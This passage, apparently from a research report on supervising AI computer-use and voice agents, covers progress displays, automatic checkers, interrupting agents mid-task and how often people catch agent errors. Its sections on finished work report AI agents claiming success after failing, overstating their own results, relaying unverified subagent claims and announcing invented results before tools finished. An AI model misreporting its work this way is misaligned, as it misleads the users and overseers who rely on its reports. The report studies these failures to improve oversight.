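The averages fit that complaint. People scored 19.5 points higher on the spreadsheet with Sidekick than with chat, but only 14.3 points higher in total, which implies that they scored about 5 points lower on arithmetic. The arithmetic difference wasn't significant, but it offsets about a quarter of the spreadsheet gain.

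The size of the gain also depends on the scoring. Correcting a wrong entry added 15 points by turning a loss of 12 into a gain of 3. The 1.2 errors that Sidekick users avoided therefore account for about 18 of the 19.5 points. Chang and colleagues chose the 12-point penalty because people in pilot studies overlooked errors when the penalty was smaller. Someone who doesn't expect a booking to go wrong may watch less closely than these participants did.

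### Which part did the work

The study tested Sidekick's features together, so it can't show which of them reduced the errors. Participants credited the colors most often, with 21 saying they made the agent's state clear. Nineteen mentioned the summaries, 13 the marks for recent actions, and 12 the thumbnails.

But the colors were better suited to showing that the agent was stuck, and they probably did little to reveal the seeded errors. Two wrong scores in a column of 16 would not normally produce four failed actions in a row. And if the agent planned to type 65 and typed 65, the checker could mark the subgoal as met even if the student's real score was 56.

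The replay and the marks for recent actions may have helped participants find the wrong scores by showing them where to look. One participant said the replay was good for seeing what the agent had edited, and that they usually checked the cell it had just finished. The pause may also have helped, because the agent wasn't adding new entries while people reviewed the old ones. An experiment that removed one feature at a time could show which ones helped.

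The results for the text window are a reason not to add a progress display for its own sake. People who had the window did not leave significantly fewer errors than people who had only chat. The window's color never changed, which one participant said "made it seem everything was fine". Another found it impossible to calculate and read the summaries at the same time.

### When the automatic checker is wrong

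A booking for the wrong Friday could easily get through Sidekick's checker. After one wrong click on the calendar, the agent successfully enters the number of people, submits the form and receives a confirmation. Even if the checker catches the wrong click, the next successful action resets the count to zero, and the window stays green.

Checkers that rely on screenshots also miss some failures. In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model judged whether agents had completed whole tasks. It passed 15.4% of the failed runs on Android phones and 27.9% of those on a desktop computer. Screenshots may not show that an edit was never saved, or that an operation failed without a warning. Some mistakes are visible but tiny, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones (*OpenComputer*, 2026).

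A checker can also raise a false alarm. In a case from *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), a model saw playback controls on top of a video and, without checking the size of the window, wrongly concluded that the player wasn't in full-screen mode.

Models have judged more accurately in other tests. In *MobileGym* (2026), a model misjudged 10.2% of 118 phone-task runs, not counting the obvious failures. *WindowsWorld* (2026) compared a model with human judges on 518 intermediate checkpoints and found strong agreement (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Most disagreements came from things the screenshots didn't show, such as a window hidden behind another. Judging single steps, as Sidekick does, may therefore be easier than judging whole tasks.

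How much a green light means also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose an agent gets 95% of errands right, and the checker has the error rates that Sun and colleagues measured on the desktop, where it passed 75% of successful runs and 27.9% of failed ones. For 1,000 errands, this gives:

| | Checker shows green | Checker shows a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 950 errands done correctly | 712 | 238 |
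| 50 errands done wrongly | 14 | 36 |

Only about 2% of the green lights would be wrong, mainly because the agent rarely fails. About 87% of the warnings would be false alarms. As with approval prompts, users would probably stop looking closely and could miss the 36 warnings that are correct. As agents improve, a larger share of the warnings will be false alarms if the checker's error rates stay the same.

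Sun and colleagues built a better checker, which can read files and databases as well as the screen and can return no verdict. On the desktop tasks, it reached a verdict on 78% of runs, and 88.7% of those verdicts were correct. The simpler checker gave a verdict on every run, and 73.4% were correct. A status display could likewise turn gray, instead of staying green, when the software couldn't check a step.

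Showing what the software checked also helps. "Date on the booking page: Friday, December 18" is more useful than a green light because the user can compare it with what they meant. Comparing the page with the approved booking before the final click would catch a wrong click on the calendar, but not a wrong date the user already approved.

### Runs that last for hours

A narrated replay works for a few minutes of activity, but nobody wants to sit through one of an agent that has been running all afternoon. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, built a display for such runs, aimed at researchers and developers who have several agents going at once. It offers four views of an agent's activity:

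- a feed that separates the agent's reasoning from its actions and their results
- a timeline of how long it spent on each part
- the commands it ran
- a technical log for finding faults

Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about recorded runs, such as what files an agent had produced. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question on average instead of 145, and got 93% right instead of 80%. Both differences were statistically significant, although one score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of the gap in accuracy. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about output files (74 seconds) and about how the time in a run was spent (59 seconds).

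Participants were finding facts in a finished record, with guidance on where to look. The study doesn't show whether they would notice an agent going wrong, or correct it in time. Even with the better display, answering five questions would take seven and a half minutes. That may be reasonable for an agent that has worked for hours, but users could book a restaurant themselves in less time. For a short errand, an action trace is mostly useful after something has gone wrong.

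AgentGUI can also have a second model audit the work. This "manager" turns the task into a list of criteria, looks for evidence in the record and the files, and either marks the task as solved or sends the agent back to fix the work. In a test where small models had to produce 15 files from a fictional patient's chart, one audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The score measured only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right. For the dinner task, a similar test would show that the agent had made a booking and sent a message, but not that the date was correct or that the message went to the right Ana.

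### Matching detail to stakes and familiarity

In interviews after the car experiment, participants generally wanted a lot of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable, but more again for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. Many were happy for the assistant to go ahead with a fast-food stop, but they wanted it to check before contacting someone or dealing with email. Participants disagreed about updates while music was playing or passengers were in the car, and many asked for a way to mute the voice. They were predicting their preferences after about an hour with a scripted assistant, so they might behave differently over months of use.

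If an assistant shows fewer steps as users come to trust it, they are less likely to notice its occasional mistakes. It is safer to cut the spoken updates first and leave the details on the screen. Some details also change each time, even in a familiar errand. Someone who books Trattoria Lucia every month doesn't need to hear that the assistant is opening the website, but the date should stay visible.

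An assistant could try to learn how much detail each person wants, but current memory systems aren't good at this. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them with simulated users, whose preferences included how much of its process the agent should show. Some preferences differed between work and personal life. Systems that searched past conversations for relevant passages did no better than having no memory. A system that kept notes in files did better, but it applied preferences where they didn't belong. Someone who wanted silence during routine office work might get silence while the assistant was messaging Ana. For now, a setting that the user can see and change is safer than automatic adjustment.

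The table shows suggested levels of detail for variations on the restaurant request. The divisions are based on what people said in the car interviews, but no experiment has tested them as a set.

| Errand | What to say during the work | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, familiar: a table at the usual place, with free cancellation | Nothing until the result | Restaurant, date and time |
| Low stakes, new: the same booking at a place the user doesn't know | One update when it finds a table | The steps, with the place on a map |
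| High stakes, familiar: a message to Ana, whom the user often writes to | The recipient's full name before sending | The recipient and the exact text |
| High stakes, new: a restaurant that wants a deposit | Each step that commits the user, with the amount | The live page, with the date and price highlighted |

How the assistant should report progress also depends on the length of the job. If the user is waiting, an update every five to ten seconds is reasonable for up to about a minute, as long as there is something new to report. After that, the assistant should speak only when it needs an answer, hits a problem or finishes, and show everything else in a small status window. For a job that takes hours, the screen should first show the finished parts and any problems, with the full trace available in one tap.

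However much detail the interface usually shows, it should show more when a step fails or its outcome is uncertain. For example, if a restaurant's booking page times out after the assistant submits the form, the assistant should say that it doesn't know whether the booking went through, and check before trying again, since a second attempt could book a second table.

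## Stopping or redirecting work already under way

Suppose the user has told the assistant to book a table without asking first, then sees a pin appear beside North Station and says, "No, the other station." Several things have to happen before the work changes, and the assistant can still book the wrong table if it gets only some of them right.

### The path of a spoken correction

The assistant first has to recognize speech as a correction. Its microphone also picks up people murmuring "mm-hm" as they listen, conversations with others in the room, and the television. Even a clear "no" may be the start of "no, that's fine". *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), describes models that distinguish pauses, murmurs of assent, interruptions and continuing speech. Telling whether the person was talking to the assistant at all is a separate problem.

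When a user interrupts, the assistant has to stop speaking and act on what it heard. *IHBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is explaining an insurance claim when the caller says, "Actually, it was my work address, not home." The agent should change the address and resume at the right step, without repeating what the caller has already heard.

The correction also has to reach the model doing the work, with enough context to make sense. A model can't interpret "the other station" unless its context includes the station it chose. Some corrections contain even less information. In a case from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with programming agents, a user asked for a change to a README file and the agent began to run installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word, so the agent had to infer what it had done wrong.

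How a change affects work already under way depends on the kind of change. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that take typed requests, sorts changes into additions ("somewhere with outdoor tables"), revisions ("the other station") and retractions ("don't tell Ana"). An addition may leave the existing work intact, while a revision usually means undoing and redoing part of it.

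How much the software has to withdraw depends on how far the work has progressed. Xu and colleagues use the term *commitment boundary* for the point where a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that software can execute. Before that point, the assistant can drop its guess about the station, but afterwards the software has to deal with each piece of work separately.

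| Work when the correction arrives | What should happen to it | What the screen should show |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, seven o'clock, four people | Keep it | The same details, unchanged |
| A search near North Station, still running | Cancel it and ignore late results | A new search near Central Station |
| A half-filled form for the wrong restaurant | Abandon it | The form crossed out |
| A confirmed table at the wrong restaurant | Cancel it with the restaurant | "Canceling", until the restaurant confirms |
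| A message Ana has already received | Draft a correction | The sent message, with the new draft below it |

Developers can easily overlook results that arrive late. A list of restaurants near North Station could arrive two seconds after the correction and replace the right list. OpenAI advises developers to give each changed request a revision number so that their software can discard results from earlier versions.

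The order of the steps matters too. If the assistant cancels the table near North Station and then finds nothing free near Central, the user has no table. It is safer for the assistant to check for a replacement before canceling and, if there isn't one, to ask the user what to do.

### Silencing the voice and stopping the work

Neither interrupting GPT-Live nor muting the microphone stops its background work by itself, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*. Putting the computer to sleep may not stop the work either, because OpenAI runs some Codex tasks on its own machines.

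Google's Live API, which developers use to build on Gemini's voice models, takes nearly the opposite approach. When the user interrupts the model, the API can send the application a list of tool calls to cancel, according to pub.dev's *LiveServerToolCallCancellation class*, a reference page for programmers. The application may then try to undo any side effects. The application has to cancel the calls itself, so if the developer ignores the message, the assistant stops talking but still completes the action, such as booking a table.

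Some interruptions call for cancelling the work under way, and others don't. Someone who asks "Wait, is that far from the hotel?" during a search probably wants it to continue, while someone who says "No, the other station" does not. Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, lets developers who use GPT-Live mark particular tools as cancellable, so the model can stop them when the user asks. Cancellation then depends on what the user says, though the model still has to interpret it correctly.

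A compromise would be to pause only irreversible steps as soon as the user starts to speak. Searches could continue, but a booking would wait a second or two until the assistant had determined whether the user was making a correction.

### Thinking Machines' interaction models

In May 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab previewed a system designed around this kind of overlap. The system, described in *Interaction Models*, pairs a fast conversational model with a background model, as GPT-Live does. The fast model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and producing 200 milliseconds of output, so it receives the word "no" while it is still talking, without a separate turn detector. The system's response time averaged 0.40 seconds on a turn-taking test.

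When the fast model delegates a task, it sends the background model the whole conversation instead of a standalone query, so the background model can work out what "the other station" refers to. The background model returns results as they are ready, and the fast model fits them into the conversation at a suitable moment. Sharing context helps with interpreting a correction, but it can't withdraw a form that the background model has already submitted.

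The company compared its model, TML-Interaction-Small, with others on two versions of Full-Duplex-Bench. Version 1.5 uses recordings in which a user interrupts, murmurs agreement or talks to someone else, or in which other people speak in the background. Version 3 tests models on spoken tasks that require tools.

| Model, May 2026 | Handling of interruptions and other speech (v1.5 average) | Tool tasks completed at the first attempt (v3) |
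|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 77.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 54.3 | 48% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 48.3 | 55% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning | 47.8 | 58% |

The lead in the first column is large, but that column averages four situations, so it doesn't show how well the model handled interruptions in particular. The lead in the second column is less certain. Version 3 has only 100 recordings, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also measured 60% for a version of GPT-Realtime, which would narrow the gap to 8 points.

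Version 3 uses recordings of real people who hesitate and correct themselves. Lin and colleagues tested six systems and found that self-corrections were among the most consistent causes of failure. Listening while speaking can help a system handle them. The system in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) tends to say something like "Okay, I am here" when the user pauses, but it keeps listening, so its tool call usually reflects the complete request. However, a turn-based system did better on some measures because it never called a tool too early.

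Thinking Machines acknowledges that its system handles very long sessions poorly and needs a reliable connection. A user who loses the connection on a train, for example, could be unable to interrupt the background model while it keeps working.

### How newer agents handle a change of mind

Other systems, including Gander (*Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent*, 2026), now combine conversation and background work in a similar way. GPT-Live completes 84.7% of the English tasks on the τ-Voice benchmark, but an agent can complete most tasks and still handle changes to a task under way badly.

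In November, *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how agents handle changes to work under way. A simulated user asked each agent for five things, which took between 5 and 60 seconds to complete. While the tools were running, the user withdrew a request, added a sixth or asked to hear one result first. In separate conversations, the user interrupted a spoken report to pause it or ask a question.

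| Agent | Left out a withdrawn request | Reported an added request | Reported all six results after an addition | Information missing after an interruption | Seconds to stop speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 40% | 75% | 55% | 3.5% | 2.53 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 90% | 100% | 75% | 34.5% | 1.15 |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 95% | 95% | 65% | 79% | 1.07 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85% | 100% | 50% | 23% | 1.69 |
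| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 100% | 50% | 54.5% | 2.38 |

No agent was good at everything. GPT Live lost very little information when the user interrupted, but it reported withdrawn results in 12 of 20 cases. Realtime 2 stopped talking fastest but almost never resumed what it had been saying. Several agents lost track of older requests when they accepted a new one. In the dinner errand, such an agent could find a table near Central Station but forget to tell Ana.

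After a change, Grok and Gemini sometimes announced invented results for other requests, occasionally before the tools had finished. A user who hears "Your table is booked" too early cannot tell from the voice that the booking is still in progress.

The withdrawal scores may overstate users' control, because He, Zhao and colleagues measured whether the agent kept quiet about the withdrawn request, not whether it had stopped the work. An agent that booked the table anyway and didn't mention it would pass. The tools were also mock functions, the audio had no background noise, and the tests came before Gemini 4 Live.

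A correction such as "the other station" combines a withdrawal and an addition, which the benchmark tests separately. If success at the two were independent, GPT Live would manage both 30% of the time and Realtime 2 about 90%. These are only rough estimates, since an agent might treat a replacement as a single change. According to the researchers, another benchmark, APEX-Voice, tests whether agents follow corrections.

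### Why at least one more step finishes

Even an agent that handled corrections perfectly would need time to receive them. Suppose each step takes 5 seconds, the user needs 3 seconds to notice a mistake and 2 to say what is wrong, and the agent needs 1 second to process the correction.

| Seconds | The user | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pin appears beside North Station | Starts to fill in the restaurant's form |
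| 3 | Notices and begins to speak | Is still filling in the form |
| 5 | Finishes saying "No, the other station" | Completes the form and starts to submit it |
| 6 | Waits for the change | Receives the correction, one second into the submission |

The correction takes 6 seconds and a step takes 5, so at least one more step always finishes. If the mistake appears in the last second of a step, two do. On average, 1.2 steps finish, which is the total delay divided by the length of a step (6/5). The first of these steps only fills in a form, but the agent may also click "Reserve" before the correction arrives.

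The other figures below are also assumptions, including half a second to detect speech and one second to tap a button and stop the agent.

| Situation | Delay in seconds | Steps that finish, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes course after processing the correction | 6 | 1.2 |
| The agent pauses as soon as the user speaks | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| The user taps "Stop" | 4 | 0.8 |
| The user looks away for 10 seconds first | 16 | 3.2 |
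| The agent takes only 1 second per step | 6 | 6 |

Pausing the agent first and working out the correction afterwards saves more time than speeding up speech processing. However, the last row implies that agents become harder to interrupt as they get faster.

Irreversible steps therefore need a hold, a delay between preparing an action and carrying it out. For this user, the assistant should wait at least 6 seconds after the last important detail appears on the screen. Email programs with "undo send" similarly delay the message. But a 6-second hold is too short for someone who looks away for 10 seconds, so if the assistant can't detect whether the user is watching, it should wait for approval.

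Hu and Wang (2026), in *RASSG*, studied a related problem, in which an assistant starts a tool before the user has finished speaking. Someone might ask for a meeting at three and then say "no, four". Their system starts the tool once three successive speech-recognition results agree on the details. It then keeps estimating the chance *q* that the details are wrong or will change, and decides whether to cancel at the last moment when canceling would still work. It cancels if

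*qS* > *K* + *bg*(1 − *q*),

where *S* is the cost of a wrong action, *K* is the cost of canceling, *g* is the number of seconds of useful work already done, and *b* is the cost of each second of delay. The right side is what canceling is expected to cost, including the work it would waste if the details were right after all.

Suppose a wrong booking wastes 20 minutes, canceling takes 5 seconds, and the agent has done 10 seconds of work that would have to be repeated. Canceling then saves time on average if the chance of a mistake exceeds about 1.2%. When a mistake would waste this much time, almost any sign of doubt from the user is a good enough reason to stop.

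On synthetic recordings in which the speaker later corrected a detail, an outdated action became irreversible 49.92% of the time without this kind of cancellation and 3.15% of the time with it. Waiting until the speaker finished lowered the figure to 0.58% but took 5 seconds longer.

Results on the 100 recordings of real people were much worse. An outdated or wrong action went through in 57% of cases, compared with 40% when the system waited for the end of the request. Most of these failures came from the small models that interpreted the speech, which often still misinterpreted the request at the end. A hold gives people time to correct the assistant, but it doesn't help if the assistant misunderstands the correction.

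### Stop, pause, queue, take over, undo

Users need different controls for different problems. If an agent offers only a stop button, users have to abandon work they may have wanted to keep.

| Control | What it does | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the task | The whole errand is wrong | The table is booked but Ana never hears about it |
| Pause | Suspends the task | The user suspects a mistake and needs time to look | The restaurant's page times out |
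| Queue a correction | Passes a change to the agent while it works | The change concerns a later step | The agent reads it too late |
| Take over | Lets the user operate the page | A login, or a change that is hard to describe | The agent resumes without noticing what the user changed |
| Undo | Reverses a finished action | The restaurant allows free cancellation | Ana has already read the message |

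Shome and colleagues studied newcomers using Manus and Operator. Both agents showed a view of the computer they were operating and let people take over, but participants were unsure how to steer them. One said, "I'd like a pause button if it's going off the rails." Another wanted a stop button to limit how long the agent worked on each request.

Manus also invited people to send further messages while it was working. Some participants missed the invitation, and others hesitated because they thought a new message might disrupt the agent or lose its progress. A label such as "Add a change without restarting" might have reassured them, if Manus could do that.

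When Operator asked people to take over and sign in to Google Slides, one participant thought it was asking them to make the slides. Designers should label the button with what the user has to do and when the agent will continue, for example "Sign in, then hand back".

These controls also help little when people don't realize that something is wrong. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a site blocking the agent. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not recognize that it had failed.

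Products have since added more ways to intervene. Gemini's phone agent has both stop and takeover controls. OpenAI presents ChatGPT's voice mode on the desktop as a way to "steer without starting over". A user can ask for a presentation and then request changes to the slides without repeating the original instructions. This is closest to queuing a correction. It works well for slides, which the user can revise repeatedly, but a correction to a booking may have to arrive before the agent's next click.

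Undoing these actions depends on people outside the conversation, here the restaurant and Ana. The assistant should therefore offer "Cancel booking" and "Send a correction" instead of a general "Undo", which would wrongly suggest that it can reverse both actions by itself.

### Pointing at the mistake and seeing it change

If the user taps the wrong pin and says "not here", the application has to tell the voice model which pin was tapped. OpenAI suggests sending the model a short summary whenever a selection changes, with the old and new values. In its example, the user moves a restaurant reservation from 7 p.m. to 8 p.m. The application also has to update the background task, because telling the voice model about a change doesn't alter work in progress.

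A screen can also confirm that the correction has taken effect. If the voice says "Okay, Central Station", the user knows only that the conversational model received the correction. The pin should move once the background task has switched to the new station, and a label such as "Changing station" should appear until then. OpenAI recommends that developers track the transcript, the audio the user has heard and the progress of background work separately, which gives the screen an accurate record. The label should be based on that record rather than on what the voice model says, since Grok and Gemini sometimes announced results they didn't have.

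If the restaurant doesn't respond to a cancellation, the screen should keep the old booking visible and show that it may still be active, so the user knows to phone.

The screen can also preserve information that an interruption cuts off. If the user says "No, the other station" just as the assistant is about to mention a cancellation fee, the assistant may never mention it. A line on the screen reading "Canceling after 5 p.m. costs 20 euros" would keep that information available.

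## How often people catch mistakes in finished work

When an assistant says "You're booked for Friday at seven", the user still has to check, because agents often report success when they have failed. In tests for *CURA* (2026), a strong computer-use agent's claims of success were true 80.7% of the time and a weaker agent's 44.9%. The weaker agent reported failure 142 times but the stronger one never did, so its users couldn't assume a task had succeeded just because it hadn't reported a failure.

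*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a return to an online shop, received a fake confirmation that the researchers had planted, and finished without checking the order's status. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified false claims that programming agents made about their own work and found that 69.3% of the claims overstated success. In one case, an agent raised a default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100.

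A model that delegates work can pass such claims along. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgment that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In a voice assistant that delegates, the conversational model relays the subagents' claims to the user.

A screen gives users something to check these claims against. In the experiments below that measured how often people catch mistakes, those reviewing an agent's finished work still caught only about 40% to 65% of them.

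### Three studies with Magentic-UI

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which developed Magentic-UI, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

Participants began by running three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and try again, so the results reflect the person and the agent working together.

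| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's cart | 1 of 9 | An item in the agent's log wasn't in the cart |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find |

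The agent estimated the ticket price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Some people noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another accepted five recipes out of six as "probably good enough". Better displays wouldn't necessarily change those decisions.

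The researchers then asked whether a summary would work better than the full action trace, which participants found long and repetitive. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, judged finished answers from an agent running on GPT-4o. They saw each answer with one of three handmade summaries:

- a *flowchart* of the agent's steps
- a *citation* summary, which explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots
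- a *specification*, which listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People using the specification also accepted every correct answer, so it didn't simply make them suspicious. But each summary was tested on different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so some of the gap may be because the mistakes were easier to catch. People also spent over two minutes longer with the specification and consulted the original trace more often, and this extra checking may have helped as much as the format.

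The final experiment tested a design that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption showed the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

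| Measure | Ordinary trace | New design | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new design, but it doesn't seem to have helped them catch more. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new design only because people rejected two correct answers when they had the ordinary trace.

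The estimates are rough because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so a useful improvement is still possible. The interval for time also includes zero (−1.54 to 0.12), and the one for confidence only just excludes it (0.01 to 1.88). Participants could browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the designs.

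The rise in confidence is a concern because people who feel sure of a wrong answer have less reason to check it. A user who sees four green check marks beside a restaurant booking might not open the restaurant's confirmation.

### The agent's report and the actual state

The one failed pizza order mentioned earlier is the closest example to a restaurant booking. The participant checked the order by reading the log, which listed three items when the cart held two. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the log itself was wrong.

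The check marks in the final experiment had the same weakness because they were based on the agent's trace. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, that requirement got a green check mark. On a booking screen, a check mark beside "Friday at seven" could mean that the agent reported choosing Friday or that software read the date on the restaurant's confirmation, and the user can't tell which unless the screen shows the source.

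*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu et al., 2026) argues that an agent should never certify its own work. Its prototype, TaskVM, shows what the user wants, what must stay unchanged, and what the application currently displays. Before the software marks a task as complete, a separate verifier checks new screenshots. In tests, the verifier ran on the same AI model as the agent but had no access to the agent's reasoning. For the dinner, the screen could show "December 18" as the date the user wants and "December 11" as the date on the booking page. It could also list a lunch reservation at the same restaurant as something that must stay unchanged.

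Thirty-seven people used TaskVM and a chat interface to supervise recorded agent runs. Average trust was higher with TaskVM (5.54 out of 7, compared with 4.36 for chat), as was people's sense that they could correct and redirect the agent (5.56, compared with 4.63). But they successfully corrected it in 18 of 35 attempts with each interface.

People answered 85% of questions about the state of the task correctly with TaskVM and 73% with chat. That might reflect better understanding, but only eight people answered under both conditions, and the difference among them was not statistically significant. The study therefore supports showing the actual state to make people feel in control, but does not establish whether it helps them supervise better.

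Checking the actual state once may also not be enough. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents given tasks with deadlines accepted 21 of 23 failed outcomes as done, even though they had checked the state at least once in 20 of those cases. Some took a job's successful submission as proof that it had finished. In a separate set of deletion tasks, a check made at the time of the agent's report still missed 9 of 16 failures.

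Restaurants can create the same problem, since a booking site may accept a request that the restaurant later declines. The screen should therefore make "Request sent at 3:40" look different from "Confirmed by the restaurant at 3:52", and the assistant should check the booking again before Friday.

Another option is to reopen the pages the agent relied on. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 agent runs and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest included page loads, failed clicks and abandoned searches. Their system picks out the important pages and restores the agent's search terms, filters and scroll position. If the agent had searched near North Station, "North Station" would still be in the search box, and the user could replace it and search again.

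In a test with fourteen people, HANSEL saved time and effort on the answers they judged correctly. That doesn't mean they caught more mistakes. HANSEL also found only 86.3% of the pages that human reviewers had marked as important, so it may sometimes miss the page that would expose an error.

### Mistakes that set off no warning

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do when everything appears to have worked. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a seeded error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a *silent defect*, a seeded error that passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

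Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study has no comparable detection rate for the visible failures, because participants couldn't move on until the checks passed.

In one task, the agent's code for calculating what gym members owed ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked how close people came to running a test like this.

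| What people did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways. When people missed a defect, it was most often because they checked the work but didn't check anything relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, they made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five others, they saw the evidence but misread it. Someone verifying a dinner booking could similarly open the confirmation, see the right restaurant and the right name, and not check the date.

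The programmers' trust in passing checks isn't unusual. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that one of their shortcuts was treating test results as a guarantee of correct code. Users can take the same shortcut with a booking confirmation, which shows that a table was booked but not that it was the one they wanted.

Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent, and their confidence barely changed.

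Visible failures may also make people more alert for a short time. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, people using an assistant that succeeds at most errands get few reminders to check its work.

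Detection rates also varied between tasks, from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, while average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50. The three summaries of Magentic-UI's work should therefore be compared with caution, because the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the specification could easily come from the choice of tasks.

Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, whereas experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People may therefore catch more mistakes in personal errands they know well, such as their own dinner plans, than in a search for a restaurant in a city they don't know.

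### Watching while the agent works

People who watch an agent work can catch some problems before it finishes, but they tend to look where the agent looks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 people on shopping, video and social media sites with manipulative designs, such as pre-checked boxes that share the user's data. Participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of the agent Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, or skip ahead to reject the agent's action.

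The researchers' table shows that supervision improved results in 10 of 16 tasks, made no difference in four and worsened them in two, although their text says it helped in 14. The biggest gain was on boxes that were already checked, where the share of people avoiding the manipulation rose from 33% to 80%. Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation in that task when the researchers tested the agent alone, so such pauses may explain much of the gain. Participants also ended tasks when the agent did something unexpected, which protected them even if they hadn't recognized the manipulation.

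Participants reported noticing manipulation slightly less often when supervising an AI agent than when working alone. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A user watching an assistant fill in Trattoria Lucia's form might overlook a cheaper restaurant next door. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent made a choice.

*ReUseIt* (2025) found that people spent about half of their time on web automation tasks looking for the agent's mistakes. They could spot a missing filter fairly easily, but other causes of mistakes were harder to identify. The agent also had trouble with words such as "first", "top" and "most recent", which, like "near the station", sound precise but depend on how a page sorts its results.

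Displays can help people catch mistakes. Sidekick roughly halved the errors people left in a spreadsheet, but they only had to check whether the agent had copied scores correctly. A task like choosing a restaurant has no correct answer to compare against.

### Why a sensible-looking process persuades

Participants in the comparison of summaries who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical." Accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong is called *overreliance*.

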